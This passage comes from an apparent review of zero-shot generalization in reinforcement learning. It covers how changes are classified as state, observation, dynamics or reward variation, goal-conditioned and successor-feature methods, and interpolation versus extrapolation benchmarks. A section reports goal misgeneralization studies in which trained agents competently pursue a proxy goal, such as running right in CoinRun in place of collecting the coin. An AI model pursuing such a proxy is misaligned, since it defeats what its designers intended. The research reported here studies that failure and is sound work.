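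Moving a quantity between state and context does not change the probability of any sequence of observations, actions and rewards under a given policy, so the return stays the same too. Whether a change is classified as one of state or context therefore cannot by itself explain why a test is hard. The difficulty depends on facts that survive the relabeling, such as whether one observation reveals the change and whether the agent should respond differently to the same observations. For instance, when a cart's load is part of the state, the best action in each state is the same for every cart, which seems to satisfy Irpan and Song's requirement of a single optimal policy. But an agent without memory cannot follow that policy because it cannot see the load.

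### Textures, lights, cameras, robot arms and action noise

Five common changes show how far the labels can drift. The table gives the label to which each set of definitions leads.

| Change | Kirk and colleagues | Wibowo and colleagues | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background texture that stays constant | Observation | Starting state | Whether texture belongs to the scene or to the way the program draws it |
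| Lights that move during the episode | Observation, dynamics or state | Dynamics, or starting state if only the initial position differs | Where the program stores the light's position |
| New camera angle | Observation | Observation mechanism | Both treat the camera as part of the observation function |
| Different robot arm | Dynamics and observation, if the actions stay the same | Dynamics and starting state | Whether the two arms accept the same commands |
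| Noise added to actions | Dynamics | Dynamics or policy implementation | Whether "action" means the command before or after the noise |

CarRacing, a simple driving game seen from above, illustrates the disagreement about textures. Kirk and colleagues list a version with visual distractions as pure observation variation. Wibowo and colleagues classify an experiment that changed the game's background colors as a change in the initial state, because the program generates the new background when the episode starts, while the function that turns a scene into an image stays the same.

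This reasoning is coherent for textures, but Wibowo and colleagues do not apply it to mass and friction, which a program also sets at the start of an episode. They classify changes in these as transition dynamics. Yet a floor's color and friction coefficient are properties of the same object, and both stay constant throughout the episode. If color belongs to the initial state because it is part of the scene, friction could too. Alternatively, color could be a parameter of the renderer, the code that draws the image, just as friction is a parameter of the physics. Kirk and colleagues treat the two alike by assigning each parameter to the function that uses it. Their rule is more consistent here, but they do not extend it to level layouts, which they count as state even though the transition function uses them to determine where a character can walk.

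Unlike changes to a constant texture, changes to a moving light can be classified in more than one way. Kirk and colleagues count lighting conditions as part of the observation function in their self-driving example. But a context stays fixed during an episode, so something in the underlying state must change as the light moves. A designer can store a clock in the state and the light's whole path in the context. The observation function then computes the light's current position, and a new path is observation variation. Alternatively, the designer can store the light's position in the state. Then a new starting position is state variation, and a new pattern of movement is dynamics variation. A viewer could not tell from the images which design produced them.

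Zhao and colleagues also place a change of camera, such as a new angle, in the observation function, but this agreement depends on the convention of leaving the camera's position out of the state. If the camera sits on a moving part of the robot, its position changes as the robot acts and must be part of the state. A camera mounted 5 degrees off can then count as an unusual starting state of the robot's body.

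A change of robot arm can fall outside the classifications. If a policy outputs one number per joint, an arm with six joints and an arm with seven have different action sets, so they cannot be contexts of the same contextual MDP. They can be if both accept the same command, such as a target position for the gripper. Each arm's software then works out the joint movements, and the arms differ in how the gripper responds, which is dynamics variation. The new arm also looks different in the camera image, which Kirk and colleagues would count as observation variation and Wibowo and colleagues as part of the scene.

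The classification of action noise depends on what "action" means. Suppose the policy commands a push of 1.0 and the cart receives 0.9. If the action is the command, the cart has responded differently to the same action, so the noise belongs to the transition function. If the action is the push the cart receives, the cart has responded normally and the noise lies between the policy's decision and its execution, so it belongs to policy implementation. Wibowo and colleagues treat the action as the one the agent executes when they set out the factorization, but as the command before noise when they discuss action noise. Zhao and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using separate symbols, $a_t$ and $u_t$, for the two quantities.

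### Changes that cancel out

Data cannot always settle which label applies, because two changes can hide each other. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of a mirrored camera, which can be illustrated with the cart. Suppose that in training the cart starts at rest at 8 meters, with the red cross at 5 meters and the blue cross at 15. For the test, the experimenter mirrors the scene, which puts the cart at 12 meters, the blue cross at 5 and the red cross at 15, and also flips the camera image. In the flipped image, the cart appears at 8 meters and the blue cross at 15, as in training.

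The starting state and the observation function have both changed, but the first observation has not. In symbols, the probability of each observation is

$$p(o) = \sum_s p(s)\,p(o \mid s),$$

and both factors can change while the sum stays the same. A monitoring system that compares the first images of each episode with those from training would report nothing unusual. The difference appears when the agent acts. It sees the blue cross to its right and pushes right. The real cart moves right, away from the cross, and the flipped image shows it drifting left. Since the distance to the cross keeps growing, the rule that was optimal in training tells the agent to push right again, and the cart never arrives.

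If the experimenter also reverses the motor and the direction on the speedometer, a push to the right drives the real cart left, toward the blue cross, while the image shows it moving right. The agent's experience is then the same as in training at every step and for every policy, so the return is the same too. Under Kirk and colleagues' definitions, the training and test contexts differ in starting states, observations and dynamics. Wibowo and colleagues' definition also counts this as a shift, because the cart's true positions have a different distribution. Yet the test environment is the training environment with each position $x$ renamed $20-x$.

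The number of labels that apply to a test is therefore a poor measure of how much the agent has to cope with, and a drop in return does not identify its cause. Wibowo and colleagues propose using a fall in average performance to estimate when a shift occurred, but they caution that a fall does not establish that a shift occurred or which source changed. They leave open when interaction data is enough to identify the source. In a controlled experiment, the experimenter knows the source because they know which line of the program changed.

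### Why one survey finds many observation changes and another finds none

The two classifications give very different results when applied to the literature. Kirk and colleagues found observation variation in about half of the 55 environments they surveyed. Wibowo and colleagues classified the experiments in eleven published studies and assigned none to the observation mechanism.

Part of the difference comes from the rule about textures. Two of the eleven studies changed what the agent sees in a way that Kirk and colleagues would call observation variation. One changed the background colors in CarRacing and also used a pole-balancing task. The other changed the lighting and the textures of medical kits in ViZDoom, a first-person shooter, along with the number of enemies and the shape of the map. Wibowo and colleagues classified the background colors as a change to the initial state, and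 the ViZDoom changes as changes to the initial state and the dynamics.

The rest of the difference comes from the choice of studies. The other nine studies changed things like masses, friction, wind, maze layouts and the positions of targets. None of the eleven introduced a new camera angle or a faulty sensor, changes that Wibowo and colleagues would have assigned to the observation mechanism. They describe their selection as illustrative and do not claim that the wider literature lacks such studies, so their result does not show that researchers neglect changes in observation.

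One of their own experiments shows what they would accept as a pure case. The agent in the grid sees a small square of cells around itself, with walls, obstacles and the goal marked. For the test, the researchers shifted the contents of this square one cell down and one cell to the right, and whatever fell off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. The grid, the goal and the agent's movements stayed the same, but the agent now saw things in the wrong cells. An agent that had learned to step around an obstacle directly ahead would now step around an empty cell.

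A shifted view differs from a new background because the agent should ignore the background but must correct for the shift, just as the cart's agent had to correct for a faulty speedometer. Kirk and colleagues' category of observation variation includes both. Wibowo and colleagues' rule separates them by asking whether the scene or the sensor changed, but the answer does not always determine whether the agent should ignore the change or correct for it. If a sensor adds a small colored dot to the corner of every image, the observation mechanism has changed, but the agent should still ignore the dot. If someone repaints the blue cross green and the red cross blue, the scene has changed, but an agent that relies on color will drive to the wrong cross.

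A researcher can't calculate one survey's count from the other's, because a new camera angle is an observation change in both classifications but a new texture is one in only one of them. Comparing the counts would require checking what the designers of each environment changed.

### What an experimenter should report

Wibowo and colleagues recommend that researchers state when the change occurs, name its source, and specify how they implemented it, including the functions or parameters involved and their values before and after. They also ask for a comparison run without any change. The name of the source is the least informative of these items, since two careful researchers can name it differently. The implementation details allow a reader to apply either classification.

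A complete report would first say what the state contains, and in particular whether quantities that stay constant during an episode, such as the layout, colors and physical parameters, are in the underlying state or only in the context. Readers need this to interpret the label. The report would then say which of these quantities the agent observes, so that readers can judge whether one policy could succeed in every context.

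The report should also define the action. For a robot, it should state whether the recorded action is the policy's command or the force the motors delivered, and whether noise enters between the two. If the policy runs on different hardware during testing, the report should give the numerical precision on both machines. Otherwise, a reader may blame a new environment for rounding errors.

The term "zero-shot" does not fully specify when an agent adapts. Three facts are enough to tell whether RL² and similar algorithms meet a given definition: whether the agent's parameters change after the switch from training to testing, how many episodes it gets in each test context, and whether its memory carries over from one episode to the next.

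A report on the CarRacing experiment might describe it as follows. The background color is constant within an episode and visible in every frame. Training and test episodes use different lists of colors, both printed in the report. The shape of the road, the physics, the camera and the reward rule are the same in both sets. The agent's parameters stay fixed, and it plays each test track once. Readers can then classify the change as observation variation, following Kirk and colleagues, or under the initial state, following Wibowo and colleagues, without guessing what the experimenter did.

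## Changed rewards and goals

Suppose a thermostat agent controls a room at 20°C. It should heat the room if the target is 22°C but not if the target is 18°C, even though the sensor readings are the same in both cases. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* illustrates "task generalization", in which only the reward function changes, with a thermostat whose target drops from 22°C to 18°C after training. If the thermostat instead moves to another building and keeps its target, that is "dynamics generalization". As with the cart and its two crosses, the agent cannot learn the target by watching the temperature, so it needs either a description of the goal or rewards that depend on it.

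### When no policy is optimal everywhere

A small example shows how much reward an agent can lose when it isn't given the goal. The agent moves between a left room and a right room. At each step it stays or switches, and an episode lasts 10 steps. In context A, it earns one point for each step that ends in the left room, and in context B, for each step that ends in the right room. The contexts are otherwise identical, and the best policy for each earns 10 points.

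Now take any policy $\pi$ that receives neither the goal nor its past rewards. It cannot tell the contexts apart, so on average it spends the same number of steps in each room in both. Every step ends in exactly one room and so earns a point in exactly one context. Therefore

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_A) + \mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_B) = 10.$$

If the two contexts are equally likely, every such policy averages 5, including one that acts at random. An agent that trains only in context A can learn to score 10 there, but it will score 0 in context B. No learning algorithm can avoid this tradeoff, because the two scores add up to 10 for every such policy.

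Irpan and Song designed their principle of unchanged optimality to exclude benchmarks like this. Under this principle, one policy should be optimal in every training and test environment. They contrast reinforcement learning with image classification, where each picture has one correct label, so some function labels every picture correctly. In reinforcement learning, there may be no policy that is optimal in every environment.

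The principle leads to an informal rule that a benchmark should give the policy all the information it needs to predict the best action. The most direct way to do this is to add the context to the state. The two rooms then become four states, such as "left room, context A", and one policy is optimal in all of them.

Irpan and Song also describe how agents can fail when a benchmark breaks the principle. With few training environments, an agent may find the best policy for some of them separately, but with many, training pulls it toward an average of these policies, which performs poorly. For example, if each version of the two rooms had its own wall color, a network could memorize which room to choose for each color and score 10 in training. It would still average 5 on new colors if the colors had nothing to do with the goals. The same is true of the mazes in which Zhang and colleagues randomly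 flipped the signs of rewards.

### Instructions and goal states

A designer can give the agent the goal in several ways. The table shows the best average return possible with each one in the two rooms.

| What the agent receives | Best average return | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction, goal image or target position | 10 | It goes to the correct room at once |
| A reward function when the test begins | 10 | It can work out the correct room before it moves |
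| Only its own rewards during the episode | 9.5 | It guesses on the first step and then knows |
| Nothing | 5 | Its behavior is the same in both contexts |

Instructions are common in older benchmarks. Kirk and colleagues classify BabyAI (2019), a set of grid worlds, and XLand (2021), a set of 3D worlds, as language-conditioned, meaning that the agent's input includes text. All seven environments they list of this type vary the reward. BabyAI also varies the starting states. XLand varies all four functions, but its developers did not release it as open source. Meta-World (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, varies rewards and starting states. Its designers did not build it to test zero-shot generalization, but Kirk and colleagues think it could be adapted to do so.

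An instruction satisfies the principle only if the agent can understand it. Suppose a designer numbers ten training tasks from 1 to 10 and gives the agent the number of its current task. The agent cannot work out from the number 11 what an eleventh task requires. It might understand a new sentence made of familiar words, if training has taught it what the words mean. A test with new goals is therefore usually also a test with new instructions, and a low score could mean either that the agent misunderstood the instruction or that it could not carry it out.

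Another option, called goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, is to describe the goal as a state that the agent should reach, such as a position or an image of the finished task. The reward is 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere, which makes training data easy to obtain. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* explains, hindsight experience replay takes a recorded run and treats the state where it ended as the goal. Even a failed run then becomes an example of how to reach some state. But a single goal state cannot describe every task. For example, a robot that should keep running earns reward throughout the episode, not for reaching a particular state.

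### A reward function at test time

Since Touati and colleagues' work in 2023, some researchers have used "zero-shot reinforcement learning" in a narrower sense than Kirk and colleagues. In their usage, the agent first trains on a fixed dataset of states, actions and next states, without rewards. The experimenter then reveals a reward function, either as a formula or by attaching rewards to a sample of states, typically at most 10,000. The agent must produce a policy for that reward function with no further learning or planning.

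This is possible because an agent can learn where its actions lead before it knows which places are valuable. For a policy $\pi$, the successor representation $M^\pi(s_0,a_0,s)$ is the expected number of future visits to state $s$ after taking action $a_0$ in state $s_0$, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$. The expected discounted return for any reward function $R$ is then

$$Q^\pi_R(s_0,a_0) = \sum_s M^\pi(s_0,a_0,s)\,R(s).$$

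Suppose the episode in the two rooms never ends and $\gamma = 0.9$. A policy that goes to the left room and stays there has a discounted count of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ visits to the left room and none to the right. A policy that goes to the right room and stays there has counts of 0 and 10. If the experimenter then announces that the reward per step is 0.2 in the left room and 0.7 in the right, the policies have values of 2 and 7. The agent can pick the better one without having received any reward in training.

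Real problems have too many states to count visits to each, so researchers describe states by a short list of features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $R(s) = \varphi(s)^\top w$. The agent learns to predict its future features instead of its future visits. At test time, it estimates the weights $w$ by linear regression on the states with reward values. In the thermostat example, let the features be 1, the temperature $T$ and $T^2$, and let the reward be the negative squared distance from the target:

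$$-(T-22)^2 = -484 + 44T - T^2, \qquad -(T-18)^2 = -324 + 36T - T^2.$$

Changing the target then changes only the weights, from $(-484, 44, -1)$ to $(-324, 36, -1)$. Without the feature $T^2$, the agent could represent only rewards that rise or fall steadily with temperature, so it could not represent a target in the middle of the range. The method therefore works only for reward functions that its features can express.

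Forward-backward representations, a related method, also learn the features. One network summarizes where an action leads, and another summarizes how to reach each state. Touati and colleagues trained these networks on simulated robots, using large, varied datasets from agents that had explored widely. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, the resulting policies performed about 80% as well on unseen tasks as leading methods trained on each task.

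Less varied data can cause failure. The same thesis illustrates this with a maze in which an agent pushes a point mass to one of two goals. The researchers removed every push to the left from the data, which still contained enough information to reach both goals. The standard forward-backward agent reached neither goal because it overestimated the value of left pushes and had no data to correct its estimates. A modified version that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data reached both.

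The agent also needs to recognize which states the reward values belong to. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) added random noise to a simulated walking robot's observations. When the noise affected only the part of the agent that infers the task, performance fell because the agent attached rewards to the wrong situations and so misidentified its goal. Noise that affected the rest of the agent made it misjudge its own state. Agents did better when each part had a memory of the last 32 steps than when they had no memory.

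Jeen and colleagues also combined new rewards with new dynamics. They collected training data from robots with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, and tested on robots with 1 and 2 times the usual values. The agent received a description of the reward function but not of the physics, so it had to infer the physics from its own movements. Memory improved the results here too. The experiment distinguishes using a given goal from discovering an unstated property, two requirements that a single test score combines.

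### Learning the goal from rewards, or not at all

If the agent receives no description, it may still be able to infer the goal from its rewards. In the two rooms, it picks a room at random on the first step, then stays if it earns a point and switches if it doesn't. It averages half a point on the first step and one point on each of the other nine, for a total of 9.5.

The zero-shot setting allows this approach because Kirk and colleagues let a policy use its history, which includes past rewards. How well it works depends on how soon the rewards arrive. If the episode ended as soon as the agent chose a room, the agent would learn the goal too late to use it and could do no better than guess. RL² and similar methods avoid this problem, but they need several episodes to do so.

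Even with rewards during the episode, no single policy is strictly optimal in both contexts, because an agent that learns the goal from its first reward cannot average 10. The best policy that starts without knowing the goal would still average 0.5 less than specialists for each context, so researchers should compare the agent with that policy rather than with the specialists.

MDP Playground is a collection of small configurable environments. Experimenters can vary its rewards, but Kirk and colleagues note that it cannot describe the new reward function to the agent. An experimenter who uses it to test new goals has to add a description or let the agent learn from the new rewards. Otherwise, the scores will mostly measure how closely the test goals match the training goals.

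### The right skills and the wrong goal

Even an agent that sees everything it needs can pursue the wrong goal if training left the goal ambiguous. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it earned 10 points. In the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random accessible place. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

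Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent acts competently in the test environment but pursues the wrong goal, unlike a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. It can happen only if the training environment is varied enough to teach robust skills and a proxy, such as "move right", matches the intended goal in training but not in the test.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures formally by comparing how probable an agent's path is if it is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if it is following an arbitrary fixed policy. They tested this in a small grid world, assigning the two explanations equal prior probability. A path to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. That probability was about 7% for the path of a policy that had memorized one route and got lost from a new starting point. The calculation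 quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the conclusion about CoinRun is based on observing the agent's behavior.

The training algorithm has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor continued to the right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. "Move right" therefore describes the actor's behavior better than "move to the wall", and the actor and critic had learned different proxies.

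More varied training reduced the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent collected it far more often in the test. The effect is surprisingly large, since those levels contribute so little to the training score. If 2% of the coins are not at the end of the level, an agent that always goes to the end and never collects those coins still averages 9.8 points out of 10.

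Such a small penalty may not always be enough to correct an agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training only approximately maximizes the average return. It proposes minimizing the largest expected regret instead, where regret is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return there. The agent that ignores displaced coins loses only 0.2 points on average, but its regret in a level with a displaced coin is 10. In grid worlds, training on randomly varied levels produced goal misgeneralization. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

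### Which goal an agent learns

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, which suggests it had learned to seek the color rather than the shape.

Brown and Young studied such choices on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained agents to find an object in mazes of 8 by 8 cells, where each object combined one of three colors with one of four shapes. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and the researchers then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which produced 96 more agents. They tested all 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, including colors and shapes that no agent had seen in training, for 100 episodes per pair.

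The agents chose fairly consistently. The researchers used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. Shape generally influenced the choices more than color, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. However, the earlier result concerns a single pair of objects, and Brown and Young found large differences between individual features, with crosses having the most influence and black the least.

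Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a weight and an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. In the simplest version, training on an object raises the weights of its features equally until the object reaches a fixed value, say 4. Starting from zero, training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a weight of 2 each. If the next goal is a red ring, its value is already 2 because of its color, so "red" rises to 3 and "ring" only to 1. "Cross" stays at 2. The model predicts that, offered a black cross and a black ring, the agent will choose the cross in about 73% of the episodes in which it reaches either, since

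$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1} \approx 0.73,$$

even though only rings earned points in the second stage. In the full model, some features gain weight faster than others, and training on one can change the weight of another.

The researchers fitted the full model only to one-stage agents, and it predicted the choices of two-stage agents better than the alternatives tested. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the agents' behavior. All the agents used the same kind of network and learning algorithm, and the researchers trained each only once.

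### Whether the moved coin is a changed reward

In the CoinRun experiment, the reward function gives 10 points for reaching the coin in both training and test. The movement rules and the way the screen is drawn are also the same. Only the distribution of starting levels differs, because a level's layout includes the coin's position. Under Kirk and colleagues' definitions, the experiment is therefore state variation. If the experimenter put the coin's position in the context instead of the underlying state, the reward function would give points at different places in different contexts, and the same experiment would be reward variation.

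Regardless of this choice, the two cases differ in when the agent lacks necessary information, which is during training for the moved coin and during the test for the two rooms. The CoinRun agent can see the coin in every level, and going to it is always optimal, so unchanged optimality holds. But reaching the coin and reaching the right end earned the same points in training, so the agent needs training levels in which the two are in different places. The two-room agent instead needs a signal about its goal when the test begins.

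The yellow gem is harder to classify. The training rewards fit both "reach the yellow object" and "reach the diagonal line", which disagree only about objects absent from training. In the test, the agent fails if the experimenter rewards reaching the red line and succeeds if the experimenter rewards reaching the gem. Either way, one can say that the reward function never changed, because both versions agree with every reward the agent received in training. Whether the agent pursued the wrong goal depends on what the designer intended, which the training environment does not record.

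Brown and Young count which object an agent reaches first instead of measuring its return, so their test shows how the agent extends its goal to new objects without assuming that one extension is correct. An experimenter who does measure return should report what earns reward in the test and whether any training level distinguished that goal from the likely proxies. For the moved coin, the experimenter would report the share of training levels in which the coin was not at the right end.

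## Interpolation and extrapolation

In interpolation, the test values lie within the range covered in training, while in extrapolation, at least one factor takes a value outside its training range. For example, if a thermostat agent trained on targets from 18°C to 22°C, a test target of 20.5°C requires interpolation and a target of 30°C requires extrapolation. Both tests change the reward function, but only the 30°C target takes the agent outside the temperatures it practiced. The next section covers tests that combine familiar values that never occurred together in training.

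### One factor

Suppose friction is the only factor and the training contexts have coefficients between 0.5 and 1. A test at 0.7 is interpolation, even if no training context had exactly that value, and a test at 0.3 is extrapolation.

Kirk and colleagues point out that an experimenter can also train on two separate ranges and test between them. If the training values run from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.8 to 1, a test at 0.6 is interpolation and a test at 1.05 is extrapolation, even though 0.6 is 0.2 away from the nearest training value and 1.05 is only 0.05 away. The label depends on whether training values lie on both sides of the test value, not on how close they are.

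### Several factors and the convex hull

With two factors, each training context is a point on a sheet of paper, with friction on one axis and gravity on the other. The convex hull of these points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. In symbols, the hull of contexts $c_1, \dots, c_n$ contains every weighted average

$$w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_n c_n, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad w_1 + \dots + w_n = 1.$$

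If training covers every combination of friction from 0.5 to 1 and gravity from 0.5 to 1, the convex hull of the training contexts is a square. A context is inside the hull exactly when its friction and gravity are both between 0.5 and 1.

The two tests can give different results when the training range of one factor depends on the value of another. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, friction varies from 0.5 to 1 only while gravity is 1, and gravity varies from 0.5 to 1 only while friction is 1. These training contexts form an L shape, and their convex hull is a triangle containing the contexts whose two values add up to at least 1.5. Kirk and colleagues describe the new combinations as the part of the hull that training left out, and they give (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) as examples. But these values add up to 1.0 and 1.4, so both contexts lie outside the hull. They are new combinations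 only in the looser sense that each value occurred in training, but never with the other.

The hull also depends on the scale of measurement. A context with friction and gravity both at 0.72 lies outside the triangle, since their sum is 1.44, less than the required 1.5. If the experimenter records the logarithm of each factor instead, the hull contains the contexts whose product is at least 0.5. The same context is then inside, since its product is about 0.52. Checking each factor against its own range is a safer way to decide what counts as extrapolation, because 0.72 lies between 0.5 and 1 on any scale that preserves the order.

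### Factors without an order

The hull consists of weighted averages, but textures such as brick and grass have no meaningful average. Numbering brick as 1, grass as 2 and sand as 3 would put grass between the other two only because of the order in which they were listed. Kirk and colleagues therefore apply the hull only to ordinal factors. For a cardinal factor such as texture, only the values that occurred in training count as inside, so every new texture is extrapolation. A test can also pair a familiar texture with values of other factors that never occurred with it in training. Such a test is new, but it still counts as inside if those values lie within their own training ranges.

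Whether a factor has an order can depend on how the experimenter describes it. Color is a cardinal factor if it is chosen from a list of names. If it is written as amounts of red, green and blue, it consists of three ordinal factors, and gray lies between black and white.

Directions are harder to classify because they have an order but no ends. Suppose a robot trains to run in directions from 0° to 90° and from 270° to 360°, and is then tested at 180°. On a compass, the two training ranges form a single half circle centered on north, and 180° is due south, as far from that center as possible. The test is therefore not interpolation, even though 180° lies numerically between the two ranges.

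### One factor outside its range, or many

Kirk and colleagues distinguish extrapolation along one factor from extrapolation along several, and expect tests to get harder as more factors fall outside their training ranges. When a benchmark has many factors, random test contexts nearly always require extrapolation along several. For example, training might cover 80% of each factor's full range, in all combinations, while test contexts are sampled uniformly from the full ranges. The probability that all $d$ factors of a test context fall within their training ranges is then $0.8^d$.

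| Number of factors | All inside | Exactly one outside | Two or more outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 10 | 11% | 27% | 62% |
| 20 | 1% | 6% | 93% |

With 20 factors, an average of four fall outside their training ranges. For half of the test contexts to fall inside the training range on every factor, training would have to cover about 97% of each factor's full range.

This calculation gives every factor equal weight, including those that don't affect what the agent should do. If only two of the 20 factors matter, and the agent ignores the other 18, then 64% of the test contexts are within the training range on both relevant factors. A single label for the whole context doesn't show this. An experimenter can find out which factor causes a failure by moving one factor at a time out of its training range.

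### Width and density of the training range

An experimenter can add training contexts within the existing range or widen the range. Ten friction values spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 are about 0.06 apart, and a thousand over the same range are about 0.0005 apart. Ten values spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.5 are farther apart but cover a range almost three times as wide. Testing at a friction of 1.6 requires extrapolation from any of these three training sets.

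Kirk and colleagues expect a wider training range to help with extrapolation even when the test value is still outside it. Their example is an agent that must handle a new number of familiar objects. An agent trained with several numbers of objects should do better than one always trained with the same number, because only the first has had any reason to learn what changes with the number. More training steps in the same contexts add little of this variety.

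Density matters for a different reason when there are many factors. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the hull becomes useless once there are more dimensions than samples. For example, 15 training contexts with 20 factors span at most a 14-dimensional slice of a 20-dimensional space. A randomly drawn test context almost never lies on that slice, however wide the range of each factor. The 1% in the table above assumes that training fills the whole region. With a small training set, practically no test contexts would fall inside the hull.

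### An experimental scheme from 2018

An early systematic test of both conditions comes from Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took six standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and made two or three physical parameters adjustable in each. They built three versions of every task. The deterministic version (D) keeps the parameters at their default values. The random version (R) draws each parameter at the start of an episode from an interval around the default. The extreme version (E) draws each parameter from the two intervals on either side of the random one. These are the values for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run:

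| Parameter | Deterministic | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the joints | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.50 to 0.70, or 1.10 to 1.30 |
| Density of the torso | 1000 | 750 to 1250 | 500 to 750, or 1250 to 1500 |
| Friction in the joints | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

The researchers trained agents on each version for 15,000 episodes and tested them on each version for 1,000, which gives nine pairs. They measured the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached a fixed goal, such as walking 20 meters. "Default" is the success rate after training and testing on D, and "Interpolation" is the rate after training and testing on R. "Extrapolation" combines the three pairs in which the test goes beyond the training version, written here with the training version first:

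$$\text{Extrapolation} = \sqrt[3]{\text{DR} \times \text{DE} \times \text{RE}}.$$

This geometric mean punishes a complete failure. Success rates of 90%, 90% and 0% give an extrapolation score of 0, not 60.

The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over five runs, for agents whose networks have no memory. A2C and PPO are standard learning algorithms. EPOpt is designed for robustness and trains mainly on the 10% of episodes with the lowest rewards.

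| Algorithm and task | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, mean of six tasks | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO, mean of six tasks | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO, mean of six tasks | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 96.6 | 95.0 | 38.5 |
| PPO, Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 85.5 | 39.7 | 10.4 |
| A2C, MountainCar | 79.8 | 84.1 | 89.7 |

On average, success fell slightly from the default to interpolation and much further in extrapolation. The HalfCheetah agent lost almost none of its successes when the test values came from its training range, but more than half when they fell outside it. The size of the drop partly reflects the ranges, which Packer and colleagues picked by hand so that an agent trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E.

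"Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" concluded that the standard algorithms generalized better than the specialized ones. Its results only partly support this. EPOpt with PPO had the best interpolation score, and its extrapolation score differed from A2C's by no more than the variation between runs. But EPOpt with A2C mostly failed to learn, scoring 7.7 in interpolation and 2.4 in extrapolation. RL² with A2C scored 46.3 and 33.5.

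The scheme also leaves out many kinds of extrapolation. In the extreme version, every parameter lies outside its random range at the same time. With three parameters, each of which can be below, inside or above its range, there are 27 regions. The random version covers one of them and the extreme version covers the eight corners. The other 18, where only one or two parameters are outside their ranges, never occur, so the scheme doesn't test extrapolation along a single parameter. The combined score also mixes how widely agents were trained with how far the test is from their training, since agents trained on D have seen only one context and agents trained on R have seen thousands. It therefore doesn't show how much the wider training helped.

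Kirk and colleagues later took a more pessimistic view than these success rates suggest. They see no reason to expect a standard agent to act correctly at values it did not encounter in training, and argue that reliable extrapolation will take built-in assumptions, knowledge from related environments or adaptation during the test. A2C's 63.7% success rate doesn't refute this, because the extreme ranges begin where the random ones end and at least one task became easier in the extreme ranges.

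### A small change that matters and a large one that does not

MountainCar, in which a car must reach the top of a hill within 110 steps, is the task that became easier. A2C succeeded more often in extrapolation than in interpolation. Packer and colleagues suspected that the extreme version contained many easy settings, such as a light car with a strong engine. They plotted the reward for each combination of engine force and mass, and the trained agent scored higher in the extreme regions, mainly where the force was large.

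The distance between training and test parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Suppose an agent must drive a cart over the top of a ramp as quickly as possible, and gravity pulls the cart back down the ramp at 1 meter per second squared. If the motor can accelerate the cart at 1.05, the cart gains speed uphill even from rest, so the agent should just push uphill. If the motor can accelerate it at only 0.95, a cart that starts at rest on the ramp rolls backward however hard the agent pushes, so the agent has to back onto level ground and take a run-up. This difference of about 10% in motor strength changes the best strategy, whereas raising the strength from 1.05 to 10 does not.

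If the agent trains with strengths from 1.05 to 2, a test at 0.95 is only slightly outside the range but requires new behavior, while a test at 10 is far outside and requires none. An experimenter can check whether a test context requires new behavior by running the best training policy there and comparing its return with the best possible return. The difference measures how much the best behavior has changed, unlike the test value's distance from the training range.

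### Factors or pixels

The definitions so far classify each context by its factors, but the agent's network receives observations. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued that on any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions, almost every new sample falls outside the convex hull of the training data and is therefore extrapolation.

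Part of their argument is a theorem from 1988 by Bárány and Füredi. Draw $N$ training points and one new point uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that the new point lies inside the hull of the others goes to 1 if

$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

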